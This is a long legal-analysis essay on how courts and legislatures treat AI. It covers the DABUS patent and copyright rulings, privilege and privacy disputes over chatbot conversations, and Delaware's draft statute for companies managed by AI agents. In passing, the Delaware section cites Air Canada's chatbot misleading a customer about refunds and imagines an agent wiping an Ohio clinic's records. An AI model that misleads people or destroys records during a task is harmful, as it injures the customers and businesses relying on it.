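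In Britain, the Patents Act 1977 defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of an invention, and a patent can go only to the inventor or someone whose right comes through the inventor. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin concluded that the deviser had to be a natural person, meaning a human, and that owning DABUS gave Thaler no separate right to a patent. Lord Justice Birss, dissenting in the Court of Appeal, had agreed that DABUS was not an inventor but would have let the applications proceed because Thaler had honestly told the patent office what he believed.

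### Australia and South Africa

Thaler's two victories for DABUS came in July 2021. On 28 July, South Africa published a patent that named DABUS as the inventor. Two days later, in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia held that an AI system could be an inventor. He reasoned that "inventor" means whoever or whatever invents, much as "dishwasher" can mean a person or a machine. Nothing in the Australian statute excluded machines, and its stated object was to promote innovation. Only a person could own a patent, but Beach called it a fallacy to conclude that only a person could invent.

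Five judges of the same court, the Federal Court of Australia, unanimously reversed Beach's ruling less than nine months later in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022). The statute allows a patent to go to a person who is the inventor, to someone entitled to have the patent assigned to them, or to someone who derives title from the inventor. Beach had read these as alternatives, so Thaler could derive title from an inventor that was not a person. The appeal judges read them as a chain that had to start with a human inventor, and said that something without a legal identity could not assign anything. They also thought Beach had treated a policy he found desirable as the purpose of the statute. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in November 2022.

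The appeal judges had the better reading of the statute, and Beach's ruling was fragile for other reasons too. It was one judge's decision, and no granted patents or contracts depended on it yet. Unlike the states in most of the early corporate personhood cases, the patent office had lost, so it had a strong reason to appeal.

The South African patent has lasted longer but had little influence. The IPKat's *Artificial Intelligence system as inventor in South African patent application* (2021) explains that the country's patent office checks an application's paperwork, which includes naming an inventor, without examining the invention. Managing IP's *DABUS* points out that someone could still oppose the registration. The IPKat also describes how two commentators defended the grant by arguing that, under South African law, statutes are interpreted according to their purpose. A court could adopt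 their argument, but the registration contains no reasoning for a judge elsewhere to follow. When Thaler relied on the registration in the United States, the Federal Circuit replied that the foreign office "was not interpreting our Patent Act".

The headnote in *Santa Clara* also contained no reasoning and still spread, but it appeared in the US Supreme Court's own reports, and the justices who cited it already agreed with it. South Africa may also stop granting some patents without examination. Chambers and Partners' *Patent Litigation 2026* (2026) predicts that a new Patents Bill will phase in examination for some technical fields.

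The order of the rulings seems to have mattered little to whether DABUS could be an inventor. Thaler's early win in Australia did not change the final result even there, and courts applying differently worded statutes mostly reached the same answer. Courts disagree more about whether Thaler could name himself as the inventor. Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires a human inventor but accepts someone who merely caused the invention, and a Swiss court has reasoned similarly.

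Lord Kitchin wrote that Thaler's case "might well have been different" if he had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. Thaler then applied in his own name in Britain and lost. This loss does not quite test Lord Kitchin's remark, because Thaler argued that he had caused the inventions, which is a weaker claim than having devised them with a tool.

### A picture with no human author

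Thaler brought a similar case about copyright. Another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, produced a picture that he called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He asked the US Copyright Office to register it with the machine as its sole author. The Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett looked at how the rest of the statute treats authors. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. Transferring a copyright requires a signature, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. Wherever the statute mentions machines, it treats them as tools. Millett concluded that the text as a whole requires a human author, but she added that no single feature is essential. For example,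 married women in the nineteenth century counted as authors even though the law barred them from owning copyrights.

Companies can be authors under American law, which seems to undermine Millett's reading. She answered that an employer is only "considered the author" of what its employees create, so a human must have created the work first. Corporations' constitutional rights often depend on their members in a similar way.

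None of the earlier rulings she cited involved AI. One concerned a wildflower garden, another a monkey that took photographs of itself, and a third a book that its readers attributed to celestial beings. The monkey case was mainly about whether an animal could sue. Millett also suggested that Congress might have accepted the human-author rule by leaving it unchanged since 1976. Congress's silence is even weaker evidence of approval here than it was in *Kimble*, because for most of that period hardly anyone was trying to register machine-made pictures.

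The Copyright Office had argued that the Constitution requires a human author. Millett declined to decide this because the statute settled the case, so Congress can still change the rule with an ordinary law.

Thaler asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision, and on 2 March 2026 it refused "without comment", as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on it, so the D.C. Circuit's opinion stands but the Supreme Court has not addressed it, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) notes. The Court takes only a small share of the cases it is asked to review, and at least four of the nine justices must vote to hear one. Justices who doubt a lower court's decision may still prefer to wait for a better case, or for appeals courts to disagree.

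IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) notes that both sides of the wider debate had asked for clarity, while the government had urged the Court not to take the case. According to The Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*, Thaler asked in his petition about works without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution" from a person. That description could include many pictures people make by typing prompts, so a Supreme Court ruling might have applied to far more works than Millett's.

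### How much a person has to contribute

Millett wrote that people can still hold copyright in work they make with AI. Thaler argued that he was the author because he built and used the machine, but he raised this argument too late, so she did not consider it. She also did not decide how much AI can contribute to a work before the person using it stops being the author.

Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the practical effect of the human-author rule will be "thin", because an applicant can simply name a person as the author. The Copyright Office has been stricter. In February 2023 it refused to protect the AI-generated images in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, although the applicant had named a human author. Its guidance from March 2023 makes registration depend on how the AI tool works and how the person used it. In January 2025 the Office recommended leaving the law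 unchanged. It concluded that, with the tools then generally available, prompts alone did not give users enough control to be authors of the output. Users could still claim their own contributions, such as edits or a creative arrangement of generated images.

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in federal trial court in Colorado, tests that position. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He says he entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times. Law360 reports that Allen compares Midjourney to a camera, while the Copyright Office says he is claiming creative expression that Midjourney produced.

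The camera comparison has some support in an 1884 US Supreme Court ruling, which upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him and chosen the costume and lighting. But a portrait photographer can see the scene before taking the picture, while someone who writes a prompt sees the image only afterwards. Allen can reply that rejecting hundreds of images is also a creative choice, and that a wildlife photographer may keep one frame out of a thousand.

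Both sides have asked Judge William Martínez to decide the case without a trial. The Artificial Inventor Project's page on *Allen v Perlmutter* lists a brief from Allen on 16 January 2026, and Law360's case page showed no ruling as of June. If Martínez rules, lawyers elsewhere will probably cite his decision, because few others address how much prompting is enough for authorship.

Patent law has a similar gap, because the Federal Circuit did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its 2024 guidance on the question. The new guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires a person to have *conceived* the invention. In American law, that means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. A chemist who asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein,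 and gets one, may not have conceived it. The same chemist would have a much better claim under the German rule.

Patent offices are unlikely to discover most such cases. Lord Kitchin noted that the British office lacks the resources to investigate every applicant's claims, and British law requires applicants only to name whoever they believe to be the inventor. Thaler's applications failed because he volunteered what DABUS had done. A company might instead name its chemist, and that claim might go unchallenged for years, until a competitor accused of infringement argued that no human had conceived the invention. By then many businesses could depend on similar patents, and a judge might be reluctant to set a standard that put all those patents at risk.

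### From "not an inventor" to "not a person"

Lawyers could easily cite these cases for the broader claim that an AI system is not a person. Thaler never argued that DABUS was one. In Australia both sides agreed that it was neither a natural nor a legal person, and Lord Kitchin understood Thaler to accept this in Britain. So the judges heard no real argument on the question, as in *Santa Clara*.

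The rulings also depend very little on legal personhood. A company is a legal person but cannot be an inventor in the United States, and the Federal Circuit relied partly on earlier decisions that excluded corporations and governments. Even if Congress made DABUS a legal person, DABUS would still not be an "individual" under the Patent Act. Whether it could own property or go to court would be a separate question.

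Even so, courts could apply these rulings to other subjects, just as the Federal Circuit took its definition of "individual" from a case about torture. The law clinic TLPC's brief in *Garcia* has already cited copyright's human-author rule in a dispute over free speech. But Judge Conway followed the talking-cat ruling instead when remarking in that case that a chatbot is not a "person."

The sentence "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything" in Millett's opinion seems especially likely to be quoted elsewhere. She wrote it to explain a clause about joint authors and did not need to settle whether every possible machine lacks a mind. A company could still quote it in a discrimination or defamation case that depended on intent. Stark was more careful in *Thaler v. Vidal*. He wrote that the court was not deciding "whether an AI system can form beliefs" and that nothing in the record showed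 that one could.

Millett acknowledged that people might one day build creative machines that respond to economic incentives. She mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and left it to Congress and the Copyright Office to decide how to treat such machines. In states whose legislatures have denied AI systems legal personhood, lawyers have less reason to stretch a copyright case to argue that AI systems aren't legal persons.

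## Whether a chatbot is a tool or a third party to a private conversation

People tell chatbots about their lawsuits, illnesses and employers, and the company that runs the chatbot usually keeps a record. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report on the growing number of Americans whose chatbot conversations have been revealed in court. In deciding whether such a conversation was private, some judges have described the chatbot as a tool, while others have called it a third party with whom the user shared the information. Courts have long used the idea of a third party in cases about banks and telephones.

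### Bank slips, dialled numbers and phone locations

The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before searching anything in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people usually have no such expectation about information they have voluntarily given to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey still got Mitch Miller's cheques and deposit slips from his banks without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that he had no protected interest in these records because he had "voluntarily conveyed" the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business.

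In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a man robbed a woman in Baltimore and later phoned to threaten her. The police suspected Michael Smith, and at their request the telephone company started recording the numbers he dialled from home. He called the victim that day. The Court ruled that the police had not needed a warrant, because Smith had given the numbers to the company by dialling them.

*Smith* concerned one suspect over a short period. The US government later relied on it to collect daily records of millions of Americans' calls, whether or not it suspected them of anything. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In 2013, after a leak made the programme public, Judge Claire Eagan of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reasoned that if one person has no Fourth Amendment interest in such records, a large group has none either. Later that year,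 trial judge Richard Leon thought that *Smith* had too little in common with collecting years of everyone's call records, while another trial judge, William Pauley, considered himself bound by it.

Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. It had earlier passed laws to protect bank records after *Miller* and dialled numbers after *Smith*. Ordinary laws were enough because the Court had only declined to find constitutional protection, and a legislature can give people more privacy than the Constitution requires.

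The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), thirty-nine years after *Smith*. While investigating a series of robberies, the FBI had obtained 12,898 records of where Timothy Carpenter's phone had been over 127 days. Five of the nine justices held that the FBI had needed a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision "narrow" and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place, but he refused to extend them to records that reveal so much about a person's life. He also doubted that people truly share their location voluntarily, since a phone logs its location without the user doing anything beyond switching it on.

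### Two rulings on the same day

On 10 February 2026, two federal judges ruled on whether people could withhold their chatbot conversations from the other side in a legal dispute. Both cases involved two protections. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. *Work product* protection covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit or trial.

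Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, though he later gave them the reports. FBI agents with a search warrant found about 31 of these documents at his home.

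Judge Jed Rakoff of the Southern District of New York ruled against Heppner from the bench and gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). He wrote that Claude is not a lawyer, and that this "alone disposes" of the claim to attorney-client privilege. He also found that the conversations were not confidential. Heppner had shared them with a "third-party AI platform", and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others, including government regulators. Rakoff rejected the work product claim because he thought this protection exists for lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had acted on his own.

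In the other case, a civil one, Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco, which makes equipment for petrol stations, over her employment there. Her lawyers had withdrawn, so she was representing herself. Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the Eastern District of Michigan denied Gilbarco's request for material from Warner's use of ChatGPT, mainly because it came 18 days after the deadline for gathering evidence. His alternative reasons were that the material had little or no relevance and was protected as Warner's work product. Gilbarco argued that she had given up that protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that a person gives it up only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not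 persons", even if they have human administrators in the background.

| | *Heppner* | *Warner* |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | criminal | civil |
| Who used the chatbot | a defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | a plaintiff without a lawyer |
| Protection the judge considered | attorney-client privilege and work product | work product |
| Whose preparation counts as work product | a lawyer's, or that of someone acting for the lawyer | any party's |
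| Description of the AI system | a third party | a tool |
| Result | no protection | protection, and the request was too late anyway |

### What decided the two cases

Exchanging the two descriptions would have changed neither result, although they seem to explain why the results were opposite. Heppner would still have lost if Rakoff had called Claude a tool, because his reports were not communications with a lawyer and he wrote them without being asked. Even if Patti had called ChatGPT a third party, Warner would have kept her protection because ChatGPT was not her adversary. According to one of the older rulings that Patti cited, telling an outsider usually ends attorney-client privilege but is not enough by itself to end work product protection.

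The main disagreement, over whether work product protection belongs to lawyers or to anyone preparing for a lawsuit, is older than chatbots. Rakoff had to reject *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 ruling from his own district that protected a woman's messages to the lawyer she later married and did not require that a lawyer had directed the work. The federal rule for civil cases supports Patti's reading because it protects material prepared "by or for another party or its representative", but it did not govern Heppner's criminal case.

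Whether Claude was described as a tool or a third party did matter to a smaller point in *Heppner*. Heppner's lawyers suggested that he had typed into Claude some information they had given him in confidence. Rakoff answered in a footnote that Heppner had waived any privilege by sharing it with "Claude and Anthropic", as with any other third party. A client who types a lawyer's advice into a word processor does not lose the privilege, so on this point a court's description of a chatbot could decide a case.

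Rakoff used "third party" to mean, at different points, the platform, Claude itself, and Claude together with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff might read a conversation, and the company can receive a subpoena. It is harder to see why the software should count as an additional party.

*AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) argues that the ruling would take the privilege away from a defendant who used an AI translator. The example is strong because a human interpreter who helps a client talk to a lawyer does not usually break the privilege. Rakoff left some room for such cases. He suggested that if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, Claude might have counted as the lawyer's agent, like an accountant whom a lawyer hires to explain a client's books, but he did not need to decide this. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists this among the questions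 left open, along with a lawyer's own use of AI, non-public AI tools and companies with different privacy policies.

### How other judges have used the rulings

Neither ruling binds other courts, but both soon became the standard citations. On 30 March, in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the District of Colorado considered a discrimination suit by Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer. She followed *Warner* and distinguished *Heppner*, because *Heppner* was a criminal case and because someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate. She pointed out that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and that nobody thinks Gmail users have given up all confidentiality.

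In *Warner*, Patti remarked that AI programs are tools, not persons. He had already given a sufficient reason, and that part of his order was itself only an alternative ground. Within seven weeks, Dominguez Braswell treated the remark as the basis of his ruling, writing that the plaintiff had not waived her protection *because* AI programs are tools, not persons.

Dominguez Braswell's own decision depended less on whether a chatbot counts as a tool or a third party. She ordered Morgan to name the AI tool he had used with V2X's confidential documents, and barred both sides from putting such documents into mainstream chatbots. Describing ChatGPT as a tool therefore did not make it safe for another party's confidential documents. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* calls protective orders of this kind "a practical workaround" that leaves that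 question unsettled.

Two state courts sided with Warner and Morgan in June. Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that in Texas, Judge Grant Dorfman read the ChatGPT conversations a company had withheld in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital* and ruled in a brief entry that a non-lawyer's conversations can be work product. Texas's own work-product rule covers a party's "mental impressions". ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* reports that Dorfman expressly disagreed with *Heppner*, but Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* reports that he found it inapplicable. The difference matters to lawyers who want to cite *Tate* against *Heppner*.

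The next day a New York judge, Rhonda Fischer, decided *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a business dispute in which the plaintiffs had subpoenaed OpenAI for an opponent's prompts and ChatGPT's answers. As in *Miller*, the request went to the company that held the records. Fischer blocked the subpoena after finding *Morgan* persuasive. She wrote that the Colorado court had found *Heppner* "not binding" because it was a criminal case. But a New York trial judge's ruling could not have bound a Colorado court in any kind of case, as Dominguez Braswell had noted.

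In October a federal court in Florida avoided classifying AI as either a tool or a third party. The court held in *Fontainebleau v. Boteach* that using AI does not automatically make material protected or discoverable, according to Crowell's case tracker (2026). A party claiming work-product protection has to show, for each document, that it prepared the document for litigation. This takes more effort than applying a label, but it gives later courts less language to quote out of context.

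Law firms have simplified *Heppner* more than judges have. Gunster's *The Burgeoning Framework for AI Privilege and Work Product* tells clients to assume that attorney-client privilege will never cover communication with a public AI platform, because the elements "simply cannot be met". That may be prudent advice, but Rakoff's remark about a chatbot acting as a lawyer's agent suggests that privilege might sometimes apply. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns that commentary about automatic waiver overstates the decision. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, which defends the ruling, describes Heppner as having waived work product protection, although Rakoff found that he never had it.

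Quinn Emanuel, the firm that represented Heppner, has since published an article that describes AI platforms as tools (*A Tool-Based Framework*, 2026). A large law firm is a repeat player too, and may have other clients who want that description to prevail.

### Searches of chat logs

*Heppner* does not support the argument that the police may read a person's chatbot conversations without a warrant, though someone could cite it for that. The agents had a warrant, Heppner's lawyers did not challenge it, and the documents came from his home rather than from Anthropic. The privilege and Fourth Amendment questions also have different stakes, because a valid warrant satisfies the Fourth Amendment but does not defeat attorney-client privilege.

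The wording of the opinion makes the mistake easy, however. Rakoff wrote that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed" to a platform that keeps them "in the normal course of its business". He was quoting a January order in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the order upheld a demand for 20 million ChatGPT logs from which OpenAI had to remove identifying details. Rakoff thus relied partly on a phrase about anonymised logs to reject a named defendant's claim in a criminal case. The phrase also closely resembles the language of *Miller*, so a prosecutor would find it convenient.

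How a court describes a chatbot could matter more here than in either of the February rulings. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to read emails stored with a provider. The court distinguished *Miller* partly because the bank was the intended recipient of Miller's information, while an email provider only carries messages between other people. A chatbot's user is not writing to another person, so the case looks like *Miller* if the chatbot or its developer counts as the recipient, and more like *Warshak* if the chatbot is a tool and the company merely stores what people do with it.

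*Carpenter* supports arguments on both sides. Months of conversations with a chatbot can reveal at least as much about a person as their phone's location, but users type each message deliberately, whereas Carpenter's phone logged his movements automatically. Dominguez Braswell cited both *Carpenter* and *Warshak* in *Morgan*, and argued that people have a stronger case for privacy with chatbots because developers design them to seem empathetic and to invite confidences. She acknowledged that the Fourth Amendment is "a wholly different legal framework" from work product. But because her reasoning came from Fourth Amendment law, applying it to a police search would be less of a stretch than applying *Heppner*.

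### Trade secrets and medical confidences

A trade secret loses its legal protection if its owner does not take reasonable measures to keep it secret. Companies routinely share secrets with suppliers and consultants under confidentiality agreements, so a court could call a chatbot a third party without finding that a secret was lost. The terms of the account should matter more than that label. An engineer who pastes a formula into a free chatbot whose developer may train on it takes a bigger risk than one whose employer has a contract that forbids such training, and calling the chatbot a tool would not reduce the first engineer's risk much.

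A ruling of 2 December 2026 may be more awkward for companies that use AI agents. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark suit by Airbnb, kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive and let OpenAI's Codex agent work with them. A protective order required him to certify safeguards before he "submitted" such files to an AI tool. Tillman said he had uploaded nothing, but Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving the agent access to the files was submitting them (Robinson 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*).

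That is a sensible reading of the order, which was meant to keep Airbnb's files out of systems Tillman could not control. He admitted that he could not certify what happened to any copies in the provider's backups. But many companies now let AI agents work in folders that contain their own secrets. A competitor accused of stealing one could quote Wieland to argue that the company had already "submitted" it to an outsider. However, she was interpreting one word in one order, and trade secret protection depends instead on whether the company took reasonable precautions.

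Legal protection for medical confidences depends more on who hears them. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for what patients tell a licensed psychotherapist. Someone who confides in a chatbot instead would probably fall outside *Jaffee*, whether the chatbot was a tool or a third party, because no licensed therapist is involved. Rakoff's opinion would make it harder to persuade a court to extend the privilege to chatbots, because he quoted a law professor's view that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". That statement is dictum as applied to all privileges, since Rakoff needed only to decide that Claude was not Heppner's lawyer.

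The third-party label would do more harm when a human therapist uses AI to transcribe a session. A court that treated the software as a third party might find that the patient's words were never confidential, even though the patient was talking to the kind of professional *Jaffee* covers. A judge could avoid that result by comparing the software to a clinic's typist, whose presence does not normally end the privilege.

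## Companies run by AI agents

Judges have made most of the early decisions on AI, one dispute at a time. A statute can spread faster, because other legislatures can copy the whole text. The limited liability company (LLC), now the most common form for a new American business, began with a law Wyoming passed in 1977 at the request of one oil company.

The company, Hamilton Brothers, had been using a Panamanian form of company. This form protected owners from the company's debts, as a corporation does, but the United States taxed it like a partnership, so only the owners paid income tax on the profits. Hamilton Brothers wanted the same arrangement at home. Alaska's legislature failed to pass its bill, so Hamilton Brothers tried Wyoming.

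Only Florida copied the law before 1990, passing its own in 1982. The main obstacle was uncertainty over federal tax. In 1980 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposed rules that would have taxed LLCs as corporations. It later withdrew them, but did not settle the question until 1988, when it ruled on a single unnamed Wyoming company. The IRS checked for four traits of a corporation: limited liability, central management, freely transferable shares, and continued existence after an owner leaves. The company had only the first two, so the IRS treated it as a partnership. By the end of 1996 every state had passed an LLC law.

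Wyoming's LLC statute had existed for eleven years before the IRS ruling, but it spread to other states only afterward. This timing is better evidence of causation than the history of corporate personhood provides, though a 1986 tax reform had also made partnership treatment more attractive. The ruling also shaped the content of the statutes. Many states required an LLC to dissolve when a member left, and restricted the sale of members' interests, so that their LLCs would pass the IRS test for partnership treatment. After the IRS abandoned the test in 1997, states began to drop these rules.

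### What Delaware's draft would allow

Delaware is the legal home of more than two million companies. According to Spotlight Delaware, taxes and fees on them bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. A state committee has proposed a new legal form, the *artificial intelligence company* (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), dates from 2 June. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that nobody had introduced it as of 19 November. According to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, lawmakers are expected to consider it from January.

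AICs would at first exist only inside a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt a business from particular rules. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, or their delegates, would decide whom to admit. An AIC could do any lawful business except banking, but during the trial it could test its service only with "counterparties", and the draft's definition of that word leaves out individuals. It could therefore sell software to a hospital but not serve ordinary shoppers. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices and hires staff, would not qualify.

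Each AIC would have one owner, called its member. The member could be a person or a Delaware company, although only companies and similar entities could apply during the trial. An AIC could not be the member of another AIC, but this rule looks easy to avoid, because an AIC could own an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC. The committee could reject such an arrangement during the trial, but the company rules don't prevent it.

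The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The company must be able to pay its debts as they fall due, hold cash at least equal to a minimum amount, and have assets that exceed its liabilities by more than that amount. The draft leaves the Secretary of State to set the minimum.

In return, the member gets a liability shield. If the AIC had enough capital when it acted, the member is not liable merely because the AIC was the member's agent or instrument. The member loses this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or by allowing business that the member should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. A violation counts as willful even if the member didn't know about it but should have.

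The owner of an ordinary LLC is already protected from the company's debts and can already let software make its decisions. An AIC would also give the software a formal legal position and block two arguments that creditors use to hold owners liable for a company's debts.

Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts whether the AIC would give owners the intended protection from liability, and the draft's wording gives her doubt some support. The member must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the company's creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose an AIC with $100,000 loses a $5 million lawsuit. On a literal reading, the member must then give the company about $5 million and so has no protection from the loss. A judge might avoid that result by relying on another clause, which protects the member from the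 company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The draft does not specify which clause prevails. Members also stay liable for their own conduct, which could include choosing or supervising an agent carelessly.

### "Person", knowledge and intent

Section 81-102(22) of the draft gives "person" its usual meaning in Delaware law, which covers humans and legal entities, and adds: "when used with respect to the manager, an AI agent." The addition seems to be a drafting convenience. It applies the draft's general rules on when a "person" knows or has notice of a fact to a software manager as well. The company, not the agent, has the power to own property and go to court, and "individual" still means a living human being.

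A court that read the whole clause would probably limit the definition to the uses the clause specifies, much as the Supreme Court looked past the bare definition of "person" in *FCC v. AT&T*. But someone could easily write that "Delaware law defines an AI agent as a person," which would be accurate except for the missing qualifier.

Section 81-301 may matter more. It makes the manager "an agent of the AIC", which would make software a legal agent. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, software cannot be one "at present". The operating agreement would also bind the software, even though the software would own nothing it could use to pay for a breach.

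Delaware's draft does all this without any view about what AI systems are. Its definition of an AI agent requires only software that makes decisions and acts towards set goals without routine human supervision. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, instead imagines AI directors and managers arriving once AI has self-awareness and its own kind of intelligence. The draft is closer to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, in which Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign to solve practical problems. On their view, a legislature can give an entity part of the bundle and withhold the rest.

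Under Section 81-103, a court would presume that the agent and its company know any fact that the agent has stored or "can derive from the structure, abilities, and training of the AI Agent." That would cover nearly everything a language model learned in training, plus whatever it could work out. If an agent bought stolen machinery whose serial numbers were on a public police list in its training data, the company could hardly claim it didn't know the machinery was stolen.

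A court would also presume that the agent intended everything it did and every consequence that "an ordinarily prudent individual" would reasonably foresee. Foreseeability is normally used to test for carelessness, but here it becomes evidence of intent. If an AIC's agent misled a business customer about refunds, as Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt, a court would start by presuming that the agent knew the correct rule and meant the customer to rely on the wrong one, which comes close to fraud.

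It is unclear whether the company could rebut the presumption about knowledge, because the draft describes the rule in two ways. In one subsection the agent's knowledge is "presumed", but another refers to the same rule as one under which a person is "deemed" to know. Contrary evidence can usually rebut a presumption, but it cannot rebut a fact that the law "deems" true.

Both presumptions count against the AIC but mostly not against its owner. Even if a court presumed that an agent intended to deceive someone, that would not show that the owner had *used* the company for fraud, which is required to remove the liability shield.

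Lawyers in unrelated cases might still cite the clause on intent. A plaintiff suing over biased hiring software, for example, could use it to counter Judge Millett's remark in the copyright case that machines "do not intend anything". Neither text would help much, because Millett was explaining a rule about joint authors and Delaware would be creating a rule of proof for one type of company.

### When the trial ends

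The trial would have to start within six months of the bill's enactment and would then last 30 months. Each participant would have up to 24 months for its test. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

Under the draft, a participant that gives notice in time has up to 60 days after its test period ends to wind the test down. Without notice, it must stop offering the service at once. Every participant must be technically able to terminate its AI agent, and must keep any continuing promises to customers or find someone else to keep them.

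It is much less clear what happens to the company when the trial ends. An AIC has "perpetual duration", subject to other Delaware law, and the end of the trial does not automatically dissolve it. If the member switched off the agent without appointing another, a creditor or state official could, after 30 days, ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve the company, but the court could order something else. The committee's administrator can order an AIC dissolved when removing a participant from the trial for misconduct, but this power does not cover a participant that finishes normally. The Act itself then expires, with no clause about AICs that still exist, so a supplier with a five-year contract could be dealing with a company whose governing statute is no longer in force.

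The simplest way to avoid that problem would be to extend the Act, so the gap makes a temporary law somewhat harder to end. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, told a meeting in June that she hopes to make the AIC rules permanent if the trial goes well, Spotlight Delaware reported. She also mentioned the fees, though these would be small at first. At the draft's annual tax of $1,000 per company, the state would need 20,000 AICs to raise $20 million, about 1% of what it now collects from companies.

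*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presents the time limit as a safeguard that will leave lawmakers "a full record". Under the draft, however, the committee's final report is due up to six months after the last participant's trial period ends. If that period ran to the end of the sandbox, the report could arrive after the Act had expired, and so after lawmakers had decided whether to extend it. Interim reports are optional. The public would have little other information, because the draft exempts the records that participants submit from Delaware's freedom of information law.

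One clause, Section 81-901, guards against lock-in by letting the legislature amend or repeal the company rules at any time, with effect for every existing AIC. American states began adding such clauses to company law after the ruling in *Dartmouth College* stopped New Hampshire from rewriting a charter. An owner could not claim that Delaware had promised not to change the rules for existing AICs, although owners with money at stake could still lobby against a repeal.

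### How other states would come to recognise an AIC

A company formed in one American state can do business in the others. Under the *internal affairs rule*, courts apply the law of the state where the company was formed to relations among the company, its owners and its managers, wherever it trades. They usually apply the same law to whether the owners must pay the company's debts. A business with customers in thirty states could hardly follow thirty different rules about who its manager is. A state can therefore offer a form of company, for a fee, to people who will use it mostly elsewhere.

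Delaware's draft relies on this rule. Under the draft, Delaware law governs an AIC's internal affairs and its owner's liability, but another state's law may apply when the AIC injures someone. Suppose an AIC's agent wipes the records of a clinic in Ohio. An Ohio court would probably use Ohio law to decide whether the AIC had done wrong, and Delaware law to decide whether the owner had to pay. The liability shield would then apply in Ohio, but the presumptions about knowledge and intent might not, because they concern whether the AIC did wrong. If they did not, Delaware would still collect its fees, but the clinic would lose the part of the bargain meant to help people in its position.

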